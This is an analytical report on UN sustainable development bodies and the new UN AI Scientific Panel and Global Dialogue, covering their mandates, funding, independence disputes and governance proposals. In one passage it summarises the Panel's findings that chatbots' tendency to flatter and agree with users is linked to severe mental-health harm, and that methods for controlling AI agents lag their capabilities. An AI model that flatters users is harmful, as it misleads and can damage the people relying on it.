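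Six months later the United States neither spoke at the forum's closing meeting nor objected to the declaration. Only one state voted against paragraph 18, and Israel had announced that it would, so the US must have abstained or not voted. Its position had hardly changed, because the day after the forum ended it voted with Israel against the General Assembly's declaration on cities, which passed by 148 votes to 2. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that the American delegate objected to its wording on sanctions, finance, climate change and gender, all of which are also in the forum's declarations. The smooth adoption in 2026 was therefore probably due more to American disengagement than to any new agreement.

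A single large state can no longer stop the forum from producing a text, as it could in a body that requires consensus. But the forum can do nothing about a state that stays away, and the only major economy that has never presented a review is also leaving the forum's secretariat.

### Agenda, rank and money

The General Assembly has reviewed the forum several times without changing its basic design. In a 2021 resolution, which the pandemic had delayed, it asked for declarations that were concise, focused and action-oriented. Australia, Canada and New Zealand said in 2026 that governments had still not produced declarations like this. The main result of a 2024 review was a decision to hold a full review in 2026.

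That full review took five months and three line-by-line readings. The Assembly adopted the result on 24 July 2026, nine days after the forum's session ended. According to IISD's *UNGA Completes 2026 Reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF* (2026), the delegations that broke silence late in the talks objected to the parallel text on ECOSOC. The main decisions IISD reports on the forum concern its calendar. Governments set the themes for 2028 and 2029 and divided the goals between the two years, with nine to be reviewed at each session. In 2027 leaders are to review all 17 goals and open negotiations on what should follow them. Governments will review the forum again in 2030.

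Fixing an agenda three years ahead is much less rigid than the commission's programme was. But governments have again chosen to cover many subjects rather than examine a few in depth. The forum reviewed five goals in 2026, and reviewing nine will leave even less time for each.

The leaders' meetings have given the forum a higher profile than the commission had. Leaders met in 2019 and 2023, and each time adopted a declaration renewing their commitment to the goals. In the other years the forum still meets under ECOSOC, and it has no more power over UN agencies or lenders than the commission did. The forum has improved on the commission by giving older decisions a regular place on its agenda. For example, the board of the consumption framework adopted at Rio+20 presents a report to the forum every year.

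Money is scarcer than in the commission's final years. Jungcurt cites OECD figures showing that official aid fell by 6 per cent in 2024 and by 23.1 per cent in 2025. The UN is also short of cash. Its press office did not cover the forum's closing meeting in 2024 because of the shortage, according to a note on the UN's *High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development Concludes*.

### What researchers have found

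In *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development* (2015), Kenneth Abbott and Steven Bernstein gave the most influential account of how such a weak body might still be useful. They argued that the forum had a huge mandate but neither the authority nor the money to carry it out directly. Its best option was "orchestration", getting other organisations to do the work voluntarily by offering them recognition, guidance and common goals. For example, the forum cannot order a city to cut waste, but it can create a format that cities can choose to use for reporting on the goals.

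They wrote before any country had presented a review, so they were arguing about what could work. Part of their argument has since come true. Cities and regions now write "voluntary local reviews", and Italy, Jordan and Mozambique drew on them for their national reviews in 2026. UN agencies help governments prepare their reports, which they rarely did for the commission. But orchestration depends on organisations that want to cooperate, so it is least useful with governments and lenders that have other priorities, which is where the commission was also weakest.

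Marianne Beisheim of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs compared the forum's working methods with its mandate in *UN Reforms for the 2030 Agenda* (2018). She thought governments needed to prepare its sessions better and follow up the reviews more seriously. The 2026 declaration encouraged countries to "consider strengthening follow-up", so governments had accepted her point about follow-up but had not done much about it.

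The broadest study, *Scientific Evidence on the Political Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) by Frank Biermann and colleagues, assessed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. It found that the goals had mostly changed how governments and organisations talked about sustainable development. There was much less evidence that they had changed laws, institutions or budgets. The study covers the goals in general, so it cannot show how much the forum contributed to these changes, and it largely reflects the goals' first five years.

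In a related project, Maya Bogers and colleagues tested whether the goals had brought international organisations closer together, which was one of the forum's main purposes. In *The Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on a Network of 276 International Organizations* (2022), they traced the links between the organisations' websites and found that the network had become more fragmented after 2015, with organisations clustering around their own subjects. This is the opposite of what governments intended, though website links are only a rough measure of cooperation.

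Beisheim, Bernstein, Biermann and Chasek all helped write a 2022 book chapter on the goals and global governance, so their broad agreement is weaker confirmation than four independent assessments would be. But it does fit the record of the sessions.

### The case for the forum

The forum's defenders can point out that almost every government now accepts that it should report publicly on its development policy. In the commission's early years, several governments resisted even guidelines for national reports. In 2026 Rwanda reported on 148 indicators, and the United Arab Emirates said it tracked 200. Now that reporting is normal, governments may find it hard to stop.

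The data have also improved. According to UN figures cited by Jungcurt, 35 per cent of the goals' indicators had regular data from at least half of countries in 2016, and 69 per cent did in 2025. Governments need figures on matters such as clean water and school attendance to judge their own policies and report on them.

Some governments say they use the reviews at home. Egypt's planning minister said his country's fourth review had helped shape its economic programme for the next three years. Kiribati said its review informed the budget and that ministers received follow-up reports. Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique and Brazil use the goals to guide their budgets, according to Jungcurt. These examples suggest that the findings of Biermann and colleagues may be getting out of date. However, Biermann and colleagues looked for evidence of success, whereas these governments were describing their own.

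The goals are mostly off track. In 2026 the UN judged 37 per cent of the targets to be on track or making significant progress, while one in seven had fallen below its 2015 level. Governments blamed the pandemic, wars and a fall in aid, none of which a yearly meeting could have prevented, so these figures are weak evidence of how well or badly the forum has worked. It is fairer to compare the forum with the commission, and the forum has done better on reporting.

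### A verdict on each defect

The forum has most clearly succeeded in getting governments to report and in adopting texts despite disputes. It has done least about the lack of checks on whether governments kept their promises, which probably damaged the commission's influence more than any other problem.

| Defect of the commission | Verdict by 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many countries did not report regularly | Partly fixed | Nearly all have reported, but only about every five years |
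| Nobody checked what governments reported or did | Unchanged | Reviews need no independent evidence, and follow-up is optional |
| One dispute could destroy a whole text | Fixed in practice | Delegates vote on disputed paragraphs, under rules the commission also had |
| Mostly environment ministers came | Partly fixed | Finance and planning ministers now come, but few from donor countries |
| Negotiators were poorly prepared | Partly fixed | Drafting starts months earlier, but takes no account of that year's reviews |
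| The agenda was fixed too far ahead | Partly fixed | Governments now fix it about three years ahead |
| The mandate was too broad | Unchanged | The forum covers all 17 goals in less time |
| It ranked too low in the UN | Partly fixed | Leaders meet every four years, but yearly sessions remain under ECOSOC |
| It had no money | Unchanged | The forum has no fund, and aid is falling |

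## The AI bodies the UN has built, 2023 to 2026

While delegates at the forum were voting on disputed paragraphs, the UN was setting up two AI bodies that adopt no declaration. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and may decide their future in 2027.

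### From an advisory body to the Digital Compact

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, a temporary group of experts, to work out how countries could cooperate on governing the technology. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the group finished in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. That September governments took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact (the Digital Compact), an agreement on digital cooperation attached to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The group had also suggested a global fund for AI, but governments asked the Secretary-General only for options on voluntary financing.

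Canada and France led the launch of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with 15 founding members, to connect governments with working groups of experts. It grew to 29 members but had trouble turning the experts' projects into policy. The projects depended heavily on research centres funded by a few host governments. They also overlapped with the work of the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, which hosted the partnership's secretariat and already had its own AI principles and committees. The partnership lost its independence in July 2024, when its members merged it into the OECD's AI programme, which kept the partnership's name and covered 44 countries. China and most developing countries belonged to neither organisation, which strengthened the case for a new start at the UN.

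Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the two UN bodies. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records consultations with governments in January and February 2025 and a consultation with other interested groups. Governments took another six months to agree, partly because they differed on how much influence they should have over the scientists.

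Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel ran itself and a larger role in nominating its members. Developed countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, which pay for much AI research, and from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors.

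Oweke was a party to these talks, but his account fits the resulting text. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution.

### What resolution 79/325 says

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The text is less than four pages long.

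The Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent governments or employers. Their main duty is to synthesise existing research in one summary report a year, and they produce no new research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can say that a safeguard often fails, for example, but should not tell governments which law to pass. Members may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, form working groups and consult outside experts. The Panel elects two co-chairs, one each from a developed and a developing country, who take questions and comments from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

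The Secretary-General chooses the 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. He has to consider governments' nominations and balance regions, disciplines and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the Assembly did not specify who should examine the disclosures, when a member should stand aside or whether the public could see them. It did require donors' contributions to the Panel and the Dialogue to be public.

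It also left out rules for drafting reports and settling disagreements. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a plenary of governments decides such rules and approves the summary of each report line by line. IPCC reports take six to seven years. The AI Panel has no such plenary and has to report every year, and the UN says it does not have to approve the panel's findings. This protects the scientists from political editing, but it also means that no government has had to accept any of their work.

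The Dialogue's purpose is to discuss international cooperation and let countries share what they have learned. The Assembly listed seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governing it
- human rights
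- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Dialogue meets alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each session includes a presentation of the Panel's report, thematic discussions and a segment for senior government representatives. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Because governments do not negotiate the summary, no state can block it, but it does not commit them to anything.

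States have no duty to report to either body, and neither body reviews what individual countries do. The Assembly "encourages" UN agencies to consider the results when they help countries build AI capacity. It used stronger language in 1992, when it "requested" the agencies to make reports available to the commission.

In the resolution, governments excluded AI for military purposes from the work of both bodies. But at a press conference before the appointments, Guterres said he hoped the Panel would help clarify how AI was being turned into weapons (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). That hope is hard to reconcile with the exclusion.

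The Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. At the same press conference, a South African journalist told Guterres that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest, and that member states were obliged to pay their dues.

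According to Oweke, governments had also hoped to staff the secretariat from across the UN because they did not want to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres put that office's head, Amandeep Gill, in charge of coordinating the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The result is a compromise in which Gill's office has the leading role.

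### The vote on the Panel and the American objection

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. In February 2026, Guterres sent the General Assembly his proposed list of 19 women and 21 men. Governments had approved the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list.

The US representative stated a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She presented the objection as a matter of sovereignty. In the American view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic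 and strategic competition in this century.

This misdescribes the two bodies' powers, because neither can regulate anything. It makes more sense as a warning about where the process could lead. Governments are due to agree on shared priorities in 2027, and diplomats at the commission and the forum often carried agreed phrases from one UN text into the next. A state that wants no international rules on AI therefore has some reason to object before there is any wording to reuse. But the United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier without asking for a vote.

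The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who Ukraine said managed a leading state-owned bank. This was the Panel's first dispute over a conflict of interest, and it concerned ties to a government rather than to an AI company.

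Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and called for international frameworks that would give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI. China wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The European Union and 15 other countries stressed scientific excellence and independence. The British representative asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures.

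### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Guterres told the members they were in "a race against time", according to Global Issues' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026). They had four months to produce something for the Geneva meeting.

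The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN's press release (United Nations, 2026). The *Preliminary Report*'s central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also says that governments need scientific evidence to make good policy, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until that evidence is conclusive.

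The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to child safety and the reliability of AI systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), highlights several of the findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The Panel also documents links between chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users and severe harm to users' mental health.

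On the divide between rich and poor countries, the Panel argues that countries need access to AI as well as the infrastructure, skilled people and public institutions to influence how others develop it. This supports what developing countries had been asking for, but the Panel did not propose a programme to provide it. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, and their mandate gave them little scope to make any.

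### The dispute over independence

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in their paper *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that outsiders had no way to check, but did not accuse any member of bias.

The report listed the Panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It did not give the amounts, any conditions on the funding or the members' individual interests. It also presented a broad consensus, adding only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues wanted to see where the members disagreed and how they had settled those disagreements, since the Panel's job includes showing where scientists differ.

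Their most telling example is the Panel's use of evidence from AI companies. The Panel warned that these companies often assess the safety of their own systems. Yet it relied heavily on evidence from them, or from organisations close to them, for its own account of what AI can do, including the estimate of how fast agents are improving. Some reliance is probably unavoidable, because the companies know most about their own systems, but the Panel did not explain how it had allowed for the problem.

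Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report gave more attention to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks than to harms that existing systems cause. They suggested that this might reflect the research interests of prominent members. It might also reflect a considered judgement about which dangers matter most. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right without a published method for choosing topics.

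Tucker and colleagues proposed publishing members' declarations of interest and setting up a standing committee to decide when someone should withdraw from a discussion. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps disclosures confidential but has a committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government could fund a particular piece of work. They wanted a firmer separation between the scientists and Gill's office as well.

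The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The dispute became sharper in September, when a British newspaper published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Panel assesses, and said that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they make it harder to ask the public to take the Panel's independence on trust.

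The UN's general defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN also assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, such as having a member withdraw from certain matters. Kahl, who writes a personal newsletter, considers this a good model. If his account is accurate, the UN did more than its critics could see. But it did not publish the declarations with the report, so critics and the public could not judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

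Industry ties are also more direct than the argument about donors implies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The Assembly allowed this because it limited how many members could share one employer but not how many could come from one industry. Excluding these people would have removed an obvious conflict of interest, but also some of the members who best understand how companies build and test their systems.

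### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, led by Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They had spent six months consulting governments and other groups and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the most important subject, while most other groups ranked safety first.

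The co-chairs combined the Assembly's seven topics into four clusters. In the United Nations programme for the session, these were the opportunities and effects of AI; capacity-building and open-source technology; safety and the compatibility of national approaches; and human rights and human oversight.

Accounts of the attendance conflict:

| Source | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tanner and colleagues | All 193 UN members | Not given |
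| EU diplomatic service | More than 170 | Over 4,200 |
| EJIL: Talk! | Nearly 170 | More than 4,200 |
| UN page on the Dialogue | 163 | Not given |
| Co-chairs' summary, as CADE reports it | 163 | More than 3,000 |

The figure of 163 is the most reliable, because it appears both in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* and in the co-chairs' summary, which came out after the others had begun publishing their counts. Tanner and colleagues prepared their briefing in July and probably mistook the right to attend for attendance. The higher numbers in the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* and in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, may include people who registered but did not come, or who were in Geneva for other meetings that week. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations also took part, according to CADE's *UN Global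 Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Even 163 countries is three times the commission's membership, although other states could attend its meetings as observers. But the meeting was short. If the delegations had shared 16 hours of speaking time equally, with none set aside for experts, companies or opening speeches, each would have had less than six minutes.

Guterres opened the session by calling for a global system to govern AI. He proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and a switch to renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss. The United States had voted against the Panel and condemned the Dialogue, but it still took part at a lower level. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House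 science office, who spoke about adopting AI, growing the economy and protecting liberty.

The speeches showed a clear split over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, or in those by Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The split was not simply between North and South, because Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February and Japan is a rich democracy. Leaving human rights out of a short speech also does not necessarily mean opposing them. The most promising area for actual commitments, according to the article, was access to AI, along with help for countries in setting the conditions for it.

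López and Tammsaar published their summary in September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI could do a great deal for development and innovation, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity, not just access.
2. Lasting gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
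3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to bring them together because every country belongs to it.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and governments did not have to approve them. The third is stronger than the speeches justify. The fourth is hard to reconcile with the American position that the UN should not be doing this work. The summary also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", most of what a negotiation would have to settle.

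Groups outside government had a different concern, which the Global Network Initiative recorded at a Geneva event for rights advocates and others. Those attending complained that international AI meetings had created places to talk but did not make clear how people's contributions affected the results. Participants in the commission's stakeholder dialogues had the same problem in 1999, when a draft on tourism left out what they had said a week earlier. Influence is harder to trace at the AI Dialogue because there is no draft to check for anyone's proposals.

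### Rival venues

On 2 July the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members and is separate from the Panel and the Dialogue. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Its members include several other heads of state and senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, and made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority.

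The American news site Common Dreams criticised the new commission for being full of technology executives. The commission's defenders could reply that companies own most of the infrastructure that poorer countries need, so a body without them could promise little. It is more awkward for the UN that one of its own agencies set up a separate AI body within days of the Dialogue, while also supplying staff for the Panel's secretariat. Oweke had described UN agencies as competing for mandates in this way.

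China is building its own AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with a provisional headquarters in the city. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation and build their own AI capacity, and contrast it with exclusive clubs. China takes a similar position at the UN, where it treats capacity-building as the main task.

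Participants at a Brookings discussion later that month said that the organisation had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and some saw it as more of a display than a set of commitments. They spoke anonymously, and Brookings receives money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some participants also thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing AI models for free use than through diplomacy. If so, the organisation could matter more once those models are connected to its diplomatic programme.

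The United States has turned to smaller groups of partners. Its Pax Silica initiative, which began in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI technology and rare earths, and had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. The US and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in June in favour of AI-led growth. The US objects to governing AI through the UN, but these agreements show that it does not object to all international cooperation on AI.

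Countries can take part in more than one of these venues. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, and Estonia's president sits on the ITU's commission. But small governments have few AI specialists to send to so many meetings, and the US and China have less reason to compromise at the UN if they can pursue their aims elsewhere.

### The timetable for 2027

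On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to co-chair the second Dialogue. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. The Panel is to present its next annual report at the Dialogue. In the meantime it has begun to publish shorter briefs. Planned subjects include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures.

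Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors. They have to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The Assembly did not define a common understanding, set a voting rule for adopting one, or specify what should happen if governments fail to agree. The co-chairs are to draw on the earlier summary and contributions from outside government, and the result will feed into the review of the Digital Compact.

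This will be the first text from the process that governments have to agree on. They might, for example, agree that poorer countries need help to test AI systems, but leave open who should pay for it. A stronger text might name a few priorities and ask particular UN agencies to work on them, but the United States would be more likely to oppose it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), by Joris de Mooij of New York University, recommends using the Panel's work to guide the consultations. That could keep the consultations focused on specific problems, but it would bring the Panel closer to the political argument it has tried to avoid.

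The Assembly scheduled the review for its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and De Mooij, writing in November 2026, also gives that month. The co-chairs should therefore have about four months after the New York Dialogue to finish the common understandings. The Panel's FAQ instead describes the review as coinciding with the Dialogue, and Tanner and colleagues repeat this, but the Dialogue takes place before the eighty-second session opens.

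Both bodies' survival could depend on the review, because the Assembly "may" then decide whether to continue their terms of reference. Some participants in the Brookings discussion believed that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. But the resolution sets no end date. It provides for a Dialogue every year, though it names a place only for 2026 and 2027. The Panel is more secure in the short term, since its members' appointments run until 11 February 2029.

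*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that Guterres is stepping down after ten years, at a critical time for AI governance. He had proposed the Panel's members, put his own envoy in charge of its secretariat and defended both bodies when the United States attacked the UN's role. His successor could give the two bodies a lower priority without any change to the resolution.

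These are the terms on which the two bodies will go into the review:

| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess existing research on civilian AI, without prescribing policy | Discuss cooperation on civilian AI and share experience, without power to regulate |
| Follow-up | Presents its report to the Dialogue and updates the General Assembly up to twice a year; governments need not respond | No national reports or reviews; "common understandings" go to the Digital Compact review |
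| Attendance | 40 members | 163 countries and more than 60 ministers in 2026 |
| Decision rule | None in the resolution | Co-chairs write the summary alone; governments must "agree" on common understandings, with no voting rule |
| Money | Existing UN resources, plus contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

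## What AI bodies should avoid and what they should copy

People who want more international control of AI disagree about what form it should take. Some want a stronger UN forum, while others want a new agency, a club of capable states or a set of technical standards. They usually take their precedents from nuclear safeguards, climate science or trade. The commission failed, but it is a closer precedent for the UN's own AI bodies because they, too, can only discuss and advise. Scholars of AI institutions rarely mention it, so applying its record to AI requires inference.

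### Five proposals

Supporters of a stronger UN forum want the Dialogue to produce more than a summary. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for UN leadership, arguing that AI's risks cross borders and that without coordination, national and regional efforts would duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue value the UN because only it lets every country take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), adds that this breadth makes agreement harder. He expects the work between sessions to decide whether the second Dialogue gets further than the first.

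Some who see a role for the UN in governing AI want that role to be limited. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, thought the UN should build norms and consensus but stay out of technical regulation, because it has little capacity to oversee advanced models. They also warned against "copy-pasting" older institutions. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* recommends that the UN work alongside other efforts rather than try to become the single governing body.

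The most detailed plan for the Dialogue came from New York University in January 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed that governments spend 24 months producing a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single document with six annexes. Governments would consult for six months, hold expert discussions for a year, and then negotiate a text for the General Assembly in the last six months. The co-chairs of the Geneva session organised it around four themes of their own. But their successors have to produce an agreed text by September 2027, and few people have described in such detail what one could contain.

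A new agency would be much more ambitious. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists proposals for an International AI Organization, a UN AI Control Agency and a UN AI Research Organization. It also describes a 2023 plan for four bodies to assess the science, set standards, spread access and reduce risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many scholars would combine parts of several older institutions. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the climate panel IPCC, the civil aviation agency ICAO and the physics laboratory CERN.

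The usual objection to international inspections of AI laboratories is that the United States and China will not allow them. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an article on PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, accepts that neither country shows much interest in inspections. But it points out that an agreement between Washington and Moscow looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. Chesterman (2026), a law professor who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, gives a reason to doubt that the same will happen with AI. He argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major new institutions usually follow a crisis, and that the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

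Other proposals start with a small group of capable states, which can usually agree faster. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives an example from trade. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The later talks also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of parties alone does not explain the delay. The G7 already works this way on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 its leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies in Évian and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting minors online. The drawback is that small groups leave other countries out. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries that have no part in the existing international initiatives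 on AI.

The last proposal relies on technical standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes aviation and shipping as models because their international bodies combine common standards with accident investigations and safety checks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers think governments cannot create new treaties or institutions for AI in the near future. These researchers would strengthen existing ones, including standards bodies. This approach has produced results, since European standards bodies recently approved a first standard to support the EU's AI law. But participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents.

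### One institution or many

Cihon and colleagues asked whether a single body should govern AI or whether many institutions could share the work. A central body would have more influence, and small countries would find it cheaper to attend one set of meetings than ten. But governments would take years to create it, companies could concentrate their lobbying on it, and it might not adapt when the technology changed. Because it would handle many issues, its failure would also do more damage. The result could be a "brittle dinosaur, of symbolic value but with little meaningful impact", which fairly describes the commission in 2011. They concluded that design details mattered more than the choice between one institution and many, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none.

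Maas developed these ideas in a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman, Maas resists any single blueprint and sees some value in overlapping institutions, because they can experiment and learn from each other. Chesterman mainly objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do without explaining why the governments and companies that hold the power would do it. The commission's history supports this objection. Governments knew in 1992 that a body with money and a duty to report would be stronger, and chose not to create one.

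It may be too late to choose between one AI body and many. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on China's new organisation, cites a 2025 study that mapped more than a hundred institutions dealing with AI and found no hierarchy and little division of labour among them. The commission did some of its best work on subjects that no other body covered, but the Dialogue will rarely find such a subject. It is more likely to be useful for connecting work that others have already begun.

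### The roadmap's six annexes: one text or separate decisions

Comparing the commission's sessions provides stronger evidence against the all-or-nothing text than there is against any of its other design faults. The Panel and the Dialogue avoid this danger for now because governments do not negotiate their reports and summaries. The danger will arise when the new co-chairs try to agree on "common understandings", and it would be much greater if governments adopted the roadmap.

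Camelli and de Mooij propose that governments draft the six annexes in phases but submit them to the General Assembly as one negotiated document. They foresee the last two obstacles in this table. The others are inferences from what governments have said and done.

| Annex | Contents | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| I. Testing advanced models | Common tests, risk categories and disclosure thresholds | The US prefers voluntary arrangements, and companies hold the data |
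| II. Information integrity | Labels for AI-made content, election safeguards, duties for online platforms | Governments disagree about human rights and regulation |
| III. Access | Regional computing hubs, multilingual data, a voluntary trust fund | Someone has to pay |
| IV. AI in government | Minimum rules for buying, auditing and overseeing systems | Governments would be limiting themselves |
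| V. Compatible rules | Minimum documentation, templates for recognising other countries' rules | Major powers compete over standards |
| VI. Coordination | A map of existing bodies and options for linking them | Existing forums may see a competitor |

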